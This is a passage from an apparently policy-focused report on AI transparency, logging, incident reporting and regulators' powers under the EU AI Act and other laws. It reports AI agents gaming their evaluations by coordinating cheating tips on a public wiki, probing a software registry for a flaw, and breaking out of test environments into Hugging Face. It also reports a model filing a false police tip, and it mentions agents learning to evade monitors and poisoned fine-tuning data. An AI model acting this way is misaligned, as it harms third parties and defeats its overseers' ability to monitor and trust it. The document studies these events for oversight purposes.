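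Few providers published the required summaries of training content at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five after an exhaustive search that ended on 12 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Five days after enforcement began in August, the count had reached 39, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, though companies also released more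 models in the meantime.

AIAL grades each summary's transparency and usefulness on its own scale from A+ to F. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets C and D+. The best grades go mostly to smaller developers and public projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus. In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used. Some did not name their crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Website owners need those names to block the crawlers.

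The list of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. That might be lawful if Sol is only a variant of Luna, but AIAL treats the two as separate models and so counts Sol's summary as missing.

### Users and people affected by a decision

Since 2 August 2026, the bank's customers have had a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, but the AI Act does not entitle them to see the system prompt or the reasoning trace. Loan applicants whom the bank rejects have stronger rights, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

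The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In its *Schufa* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand. It may help to explain how different personal data would have changed the result, but handing over a complex formula is not enough. The applicant refused at €13,000 of repayments a year would learn far more from being told that she would have got the loan at €12,000 than from the weights file.

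Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It can help where a person made the decision with AI support and the GDPR right does not apply. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes it as narrower than the GDPR right, because the deployer does not have to explain the system's logic. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

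Article 53 gives researchers and private auditors no access of their own. Researchers use public products and open-weight models, and some companies give them free credits to use a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that five of the 13 companies it assessed disclosed giving such credits to outside researchers. Auditors see what their contracts allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies negotiate these contracts individually and seldom make the terms public.

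| Who | What they can see today | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Training-data summary and voluntary publications | Datasets, closed weights, most internal tests |
| Users | Replies, and notice that they are dealing with AI | System prompt, filters, often the full reasoning trace |
| People affected by a decision | An explanation of the decision, if the GDPR or Article 86 applies | The model and its data |
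| Deployers | The prompts, documents and settings they control, plus Annex XII information if they build on the model | Closed weights, training data, most of the provider's tests |
| Researchers | Public products and open-weight models, sometimes with free credits | Training data and closed weights |
| Auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract leaves out |
| Regulators | Annex XI documentation on request, and more through compulsory powers | Weights and datasets, unless they use those powers |

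Even AI companies cannot always see all the use of their models. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that their customers do not give them full information about how, and how much, people use the models.

### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more,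 which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The averages for 15 of the index's 18 categories show where the gaps are.

| Area | Category | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Data acquisition | 31% |
| Resources | Data properties | 15% |
| Resources | Computing power | 26% |
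| Model | Model information | 38% |
| Model | Access to the model | 40% |
| Model | Capabilities | 40% |
| Model | Risks | 32% |
| Model | Safeguards in the model | 37% |
| Model | Release | 69% |
| Use | Usage data | 25% |
| Use | Impact | 29% |
| Use | Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Use | Rules for the model's behaviour | 67% |
| Use | Rules for users | 69% |
| Use | Safeguards for applications | 75% |

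Companies publish their rules more readily than their data. The relatively high score for behaviour rules also covers two of the newer layers, because it counts whether a company discloses a default system prompt and lets users see reasoning traces. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results from internal tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None of the 13 reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model with a high score is capable or had memorised the answers.

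The average score was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because they replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. Individual disclosures and companies' willingness to take part are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

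The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point for clearly describing a weak policy. The scores also depend on how much effort companies make and who their customers are. Three of the four companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places. Business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the risk.

### Degrees of release

In 2023, the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman proposed that developers and regulators place models on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, instead of treating them as simply one or the other. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed model. The levels in between, from less to more open, are gradual or staged release, hosted access through the developer's own website, access through an application programming interface (API), and downloadable weights. A fully open model also has public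 data and code. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger versions over several months in 2019 while it watched for misuse. The bank uses its model through an API.

The gradient lets developers consider safety as well as openness. Ferrari cites Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers took offline partly over safety concerns, and argues that an open model without adequate safeguards may be no better than a well-protected closed one. A developer can also move along the gradient as it learns how people use a model, though it cannot take back weights that others have downloaded.

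For inspection, the table of layers is more useful than a model's position on the gradient, because a developer can open one layer and close another. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the index, while Writer kept its flagship model's weights closed and scored 72. Open weights also usually come without full information about the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

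### Disclosure without accountability

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems. There are good reasons to keep some safety and security details confidential, and only experts can make sense of others. Published test results rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose independent auditing with deep access to non-public information. Brundage runs an organisation that promotes such audits, but the index supports their argument by showing that few companies publish enough for anyone to repeat their tests.

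Disclosure can also fail when a provider fills in every field of its training-data summary with phrases too broad for a newspaper to find out whether its articles are in the data. AIAL accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the duty to disclose, and the AI Office's limited checks make that easier.

Even poor disclosure can have consequences. AIAL could identify missing and vague summaries only because the law required summaries and specified their contents, and the AI Office is now investigating compliance. People can also act on disclosed information without understanding the whole model. A website owner who knows a crawler's name can block it, and an applicant who is told why a loan was refused can challenge the decision.

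The Law Society of Ireland points out that publishing the sources of training data may expose providers to legal claims, and Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Confidential documentation for the AI Office reduces this risk, because a provider can name a source to the regulator without naming it to potential plaintiffs. Copyright holders then depend on the AI Office to act, but it has said it will not decide individual copyright disputes.

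## Watching systems in use through registers, logs and incident reports

When a provider prepares documentation for the AI Office, it describes the model as it is at that time. An authority can follow a system after release, without access to its weights, by consulting registers of the systems on offer, logs of what each one did, and companies' own reports of what went wrong.

### China's algorithm filings

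Since 1 March 2022, companies in China have had to file recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. They must file within ten working days of launching the service. A company states its name, the kind of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm and a text for publication. If these details change, it must update them within ten working days.

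The regulator publishes the text along with a filing number, which the service must display. The text is short and covers the algorithm's purpose, where the company uses it and roughly how it works. The regulator does not publish the self-assessment, which covers data, models and risks. The public can learn that a delivery app uses an algorithm to assign orders to riders, but usually not how much weight the algorithm gives to speed.

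Rules from August 2023 require public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and complete a more demanding filing. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed this filing, and another 105 applications that only call a registered model had completed a lighter procedure with local offices. Such applications must show the name and number of the model they use. If a model proves faulty, officials can look up the applications that depend on it.

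### The EU database of high-risk systems

Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register systems in listed high-risk fields, such as credit scoring or recruitment, in an EU database before release. Each entry gives the system's purpose, a concise description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Public bodies also register their use of such systems and summarise their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers to register systems in these fields that they have judged not to be high-risk. Without registration, authorities would have little chance of checking those judgements.

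Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. As a result, the public learns least about some of the uses that have the most power over individuals.

Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, the bank does not have to register its credit model before December 2027. If it bought the model from a software company, that company would make the entry, which would not show that the bank was a customer. The chat assistant would not be in the register at all. The Chinese and EU registers both give an authority a name and a starting point, but companies write the entries, and a bank can rewrite its system prompt without changing them. Neither register covers an AI company's own tests of its models, where the best-known incidents of 2026 began.

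### What a usable log contains

Logs matter most for *agents*, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe as AI systems that plan, use external tools and carry out several steps with little human involvement. Suppose the bank lets its assistant block cards. A customer writes that she can't find hers, and the software records this:

```
14:02:07  model M-4.1 (fingerprint 9f3c), system prompt v37
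14:02:07  customer message: "I can't find my card"
14:02:08  document retrieved: lost-cards, version of 3 March
14:02:09  tool call: block_card(card ending 4417)
14:02:09  permission check: allowed by rule 12, no approval needed
14:02:10  tool result: card blocked
```

The customer's card was in her other coat, and she now cannot pay for her shopping. An investigator can tell from the first line which model and prompt to test. The retrieved document may show that the bank's instructions were to block every missing card at once, in which case the model followed its instructions. The tool call records what the agent did, which can differ from what it told the customer. The permission check shows that no employee had a chance to stop the action, because rule 12 let the agent act alone. The investigator can use the times to match these entries to the card system's records. A transcript of the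 conversation would contain only the second line and the assistant's reply.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and follow its operation in use, but the article does not list the fields above. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

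Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks keep their logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, often for much longer. German high-frequency traders, by comparison, must keep their data for five years. If a job applicant first suspects discrimination eight months after applying, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs that could show it.

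These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules. European standards, including one on AI system logging, are meant to supply the technical detail, but they were still in draft when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. At that time the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

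### Rebuilding an event from the records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting evidence after an incident in order of how quickly it disappears, starting with the fastest. New requests can overwrite a model's activations within moments, and the full text behind each answer disappears nearly as quickly. Logs last longer, if the company kept any. The bank's document store also lasts, but staff keep changing it, so an investigator needs a dated copy. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of the cause, but they usually stay with the model's developer, out of reach of the firm that first notices the harm.

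In one hypothetical case, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and the incident ends with an unauthorised transaction. The firm freezes its document store and exports its logs with fingerprints and timestamps. It lines up prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and permission checks, then reruns the same inputs through the parts of the system it controls. One document looks suspicious but does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the permission checks worked as configured. That leaves the model as the most likely source, and the developer traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

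The firm's incident report gives a confidence level for each finding. Confidence is high for the poisoned data and medium for the firm's reconstruction. It is low for the behaviour the regulator observed from outside, because the developer has since updated the model.

Real cases are unlikely to fit together so well. A rerun may give a different answer by chance, and methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a collection of real investigations.

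Outsiders have reconstructed an incident without any of the company's logs. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had filled DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, with messages to one another. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. They could do this because a wiki keeps its own log. If the agents had used a private channel, only OpenAI would have had the evidence.

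### When a company has to report

Incident reports are meant to spare authorities this kind of investigation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Two US states have since done the same.

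| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | Serious incident with at least a reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Depends on the high-risk rules, due from December 2027 |
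| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to a new state office | Critical safety incident, largely as in California | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Both EU articles use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces this definition, along with industry complaints that it is vague.

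The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show compliance, allows two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) attributes limits of two and 15 days to Article 55, which contains no number of days. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could spoil the evidence before informing the authorities.

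California's triggers are narrower. They cover death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining trigger requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

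### The wiki in Graz

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki for roughly two months in the spring of 2026 to share tips on cheating in tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. The site belongs to Graz in Austria, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) puts the number of messages at about 18,000. Reuters broke the story on 4 September and reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such behaviour.

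The wiki incident does not clearly meet any of the EU's reporting triggers. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, checks it against the definition and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure and no published sign of a fundamental rights breach. Clutter on a dormant wiki is also hard to call serious harm to property. The Code's five-day deadline for security breaches does not obviously apply, since anyone was allowed to edit the site. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, also finds that the incident does not fit cleanly into either the breach or the harm category.

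Hennis notes that the Code has a category below serious incidents, the "near miss", which does not appear in the Act. Companies that sign the Code must consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but they report only serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore not learn of near misses, even though they are the most useful information for an early warning system.

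The result is similar in American law. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception trigger could apply in California, and it would take a good argument to show that cheating on tests materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because its triggers included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. New York later replaced those triggers with ones modelled on California's.

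OpenAI seems to have reported the wiki incident anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming on 7 September that a report had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's confirmation, which several outlets carried, is the better evidence, though the two accounts may differ over what counts as a formal report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the Commission would not give the date of the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

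Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems. OpenAI had reported the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The reporting threshold would then cover an attack on another company but may miss the odd behaviour that precedes one. The wiki messages came before the break-in, and in both cases agents used a shared message board to work out how to cheat.

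OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour in mid-September. The company wrote the framework itself and can change it, but this is still an improvement on November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip had taken two months to detect and report, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month.

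A false lead in a murder inquiry could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion. This one did neither, so it would not have been a serious incident under the EU definition or a critical safety incident in California. A lower threshold would not have been enough on its own, because reporting deadlines generally run from when a company learns of an incident. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would not start until someone at the company noticed.

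Companies therefore have to look for incidents before they can report them. The Code of Practice requires them to track and document relevant information in advance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, explains that this is because the early signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. Hennis notes that the Code names public forums and software repositories among the places a company may watch. Someone watching them might have found both the wiki posts and the activity on RubyGems.

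Deadlines that depend on awareness also reward companies for monitoring less. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that minimal monitoring lets a company plausibly claim ignorance, while thorough monitoring creates evidence against it. The Code reduces this problem slightly by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Starting the deadline period when a competent company should have noticed the incident would help more, although authorities and companies would then argue about when that was.

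### Supervision in real time

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, think supervising autonomous agents after the fact will not work. An agent can act many times before anyone reads a report, and its behaviour in one incident is a poor guide to its behaviour in the next. They want human reviewers to have real-time access to logs, test results and system documentation, clear routes for raising an alarm, and possibly the power to suspend a system.

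The best argument for involving the regulator directly comes from the Mills Review, a 2026 report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that Reed and colleagues discuss. Many financial firms rely on the same few models and cloud platforms. If an update makes a model slightly worse at recognising customers in financial difficulty, each bank may see only a few more complaints, which could be due to chance. A supervisor watching twenty banks could notice that the extra complaints all began on the same day. The review recommends that the authority build a supervisory system that uses AI agents.

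Before today's chatbots, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously test deployed systems, such as commercial face recognition, for bias and other harms. Governments would test products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to company data. This approach avoids most objections, but it would not reveal what an agent did for a particular customer.

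Privacy is a serious objection to going further. German petrol stations send only a few numbers about fuel when they report prices in real time, whereas a live feed of a bank's chat logs would give a public authority details of people's debts, illnesses and divorces, often in their own words. Much of the benefit is available without the text. The bank could send counts of blocked cards, failed permission checks and complaints, along with the model version in use. That information would be enough for the comparison across twenty banks, and the bank could keep the conversations for an investigator who has a reason to ask for them.

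The volume of logs is a harder problem. If the assistant holds 20,000 conversations a day, reading them at two minutes each would take 83 people eight hours. An automatic filter reduces the work, but if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it raises about 200 false alarms a day. If ten of the 20,000 conversations are harmful and the filter catches them all, about one alarm in 21 is real. One bank's compliance staff could check that many alarms, but an authority that supervises hundreds of firms could not. Tracking only counts and trends also reduces the work, but it misses rare events, such as a single false police tip.

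Agents also complicate automatic monitoring, because training that rewards them for reaching a goal can teach them to evade monitors. Reed and colleagues raise this risk themselves, and it would apply to the regulator's monitors as much as to the company's.

Authorities need staff who can tell a real alarm from a false one. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have such staff. They suggest that only the major AI providers may have the expertise, in which case the law might require those providers to do the analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to develop the expertise in-house, partly to depend less on outsiders. Their approach costs more and takes years, but the wiki case supports it. An authority that left the analysis to OpenAI would have relied on a company whose leadership, according to Reuters, had known about the agents for weeks without telling the public.

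## Legal powers to demand information and test models

When a company reports late or vaguely, an authority needs the legal power to demand answers. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission and to national authorities. The Commission, acting mostly through its AI Office, supervises the company that trained the bank's language model. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as the bank's credit model.

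### Requests for information

If the bank suspects that a weakness in the underlying model makes its assistant mishandle misspelt questions, it can tell the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, also mentions new tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

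Under Article 91, the Commission may ask the AI company for the documentation it has to keep and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The additional information would probably help the bank more, because the company has to document how it tested the model, but its summary may leave out a test on misspelt text. The Commission could ask for that test to judge whether the company told the bank enough about the model's limitations.

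The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending it a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

Outside experts can start the process too. The European Commission has appointed 60 of them to a scientific panel, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI companies losing control of their models. The panel can seek information through the Commission if a third of its members agree, and it can issue a formal alert about a model by simple majority. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes such an alert as a trigger for the Commission's other powers, including evaluations.

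### Testing the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model after consulting a board of member state representatives. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, such as a possible ability to attack power grids, without first requesting information.

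The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the testing. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (text as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). An ordinary API gives black-box access, so the Office could send the model thousands of misspelt questions but could not see why it failed on some of them. Source code would add little, because it does not contain the weights.

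The Act doesn't mention weights here, although "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include them. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets the procedures for evaluations and fines. A draft of the procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

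### Fines for refusing or misleading

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the limit is €15 million.

The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks its duties under the Act, ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or refuses access to its model. A company with something serious to hide therefore cannot count on a lower fine for staying silent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

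If a company does not answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not responding (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

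### High-risk systems and their source code

Article 74 of the EU AI Act is the main rule for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it gives the responsible authority full access to the documentation and to the data that the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as the authority needs them for its work. For a bank's credit model, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

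Source code is harder to get. The authority has to give reasons and satisfy two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it can do with the data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

This order suits conventional software, where the code contains the rules and is often the company's main secret. It suits the bank's neural network less well, because the Act puts the strictest conditions on access to the code, which reveals little beyond the inputs and the cut-off. The training data, which the supervisor can get more easily, might show that the bank had hardly ever lent to self-employed people.

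Article 74 doesn't mention weights either. A supervisor who wanted them could argue that they count as source code, or rely on the EU's general law on product checks, which covers technical data and embedded software. That law also allows inspectors to buy products under a false identity and take them apart. The nearest equivalent for a loan service would be to submit fictitious applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's age.

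A high-risk system may depend on another company's general-purpose model. If a supervisor can't get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what the Office considers relevant. A company that misleads a national authority can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, a lower maximum than for misleading the Commission. Until December 2027, though, a supervisor has no high-risk requirements to enforce against the credit model.

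### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, three weeks after it gained its powers. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* wrongly gives the date as 1 September; Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

The European Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release.

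It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. Virkkunen named no companies at the time and said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen reported that in mid-September the Commission still had not said whether either company had received one. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that both had received requests, along with several Chinese firms.

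Two later reports suggest that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were separate from the August round. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had first voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October. Most probably, neither company was in the August round and both received requests by early October, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

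In November, the Commission sent both companies further questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

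### Testing with 36 people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The whole Office is larger, and the unit can bring in outside experts. Still, if each evaluation took six people two months, the unit could complete 36 evaluations a year if it did nothing else. AIAL's tracker covers 126 models. Far fewer pose systemic risk, but their developers replace them often.

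More staff would not solve the whole problem. Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so capable that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified people and time (InternetUA, *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту*, 2026).

By 10 September 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also testing two of the most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. The EU got access after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and that the agency still had no access to the newer version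 5.1.

These tests came from negotiation, not from Article 92. They show that an EU agency can get access to a restricted model without a legal order, but Anthropic controlled the date and the version. Most of the talks took place before August, when the Commission gained the power to fine anyone for refusing. The next negotiation over a restricted model will better show whether the power to compel access makes it faster.

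### Models that stay inside the company

An AI company may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part.

The AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission's powers cover these incidents rely on this exemption, since both companies' agents broke out during tests. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that exception is hard to apply to an accident. OpenAI meant to test its agents in an isolated environment, not on Hugging Face's servers.

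Andrš argues that companies cannot assume that an internal model is out of scope. One of the Act's recitals supports this view, treating a provider's own model as outside the market only if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts a company's meeting notes would therefore be outside the Act, but one that handles customers' complaints would be covered even if no customer ever saw it. It is harder to say whether a model that writes much of the code for the company's next chatbot is essential to that product, because the company could have written the code without it, only more slowly.

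Companies that already sell powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives the Commission a second argument. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems safer for Sol, which OpenAI was selling. It is weaker for the internal-only model, unless the Commission can show that OpenAI's handling of that model also bears on the risks of the models it sells. No court has ruled on either argument.

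California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developers write these summaries themselves, and the law gives the state no right to examine the models. China's rules on generative AI do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering a service to the public in mainland China.

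### The United States

Virkkunen told Axios that Europe regulates in advance, while American rules often come from court cases. The same contrast applies to investigations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices even without a law specific to AI.

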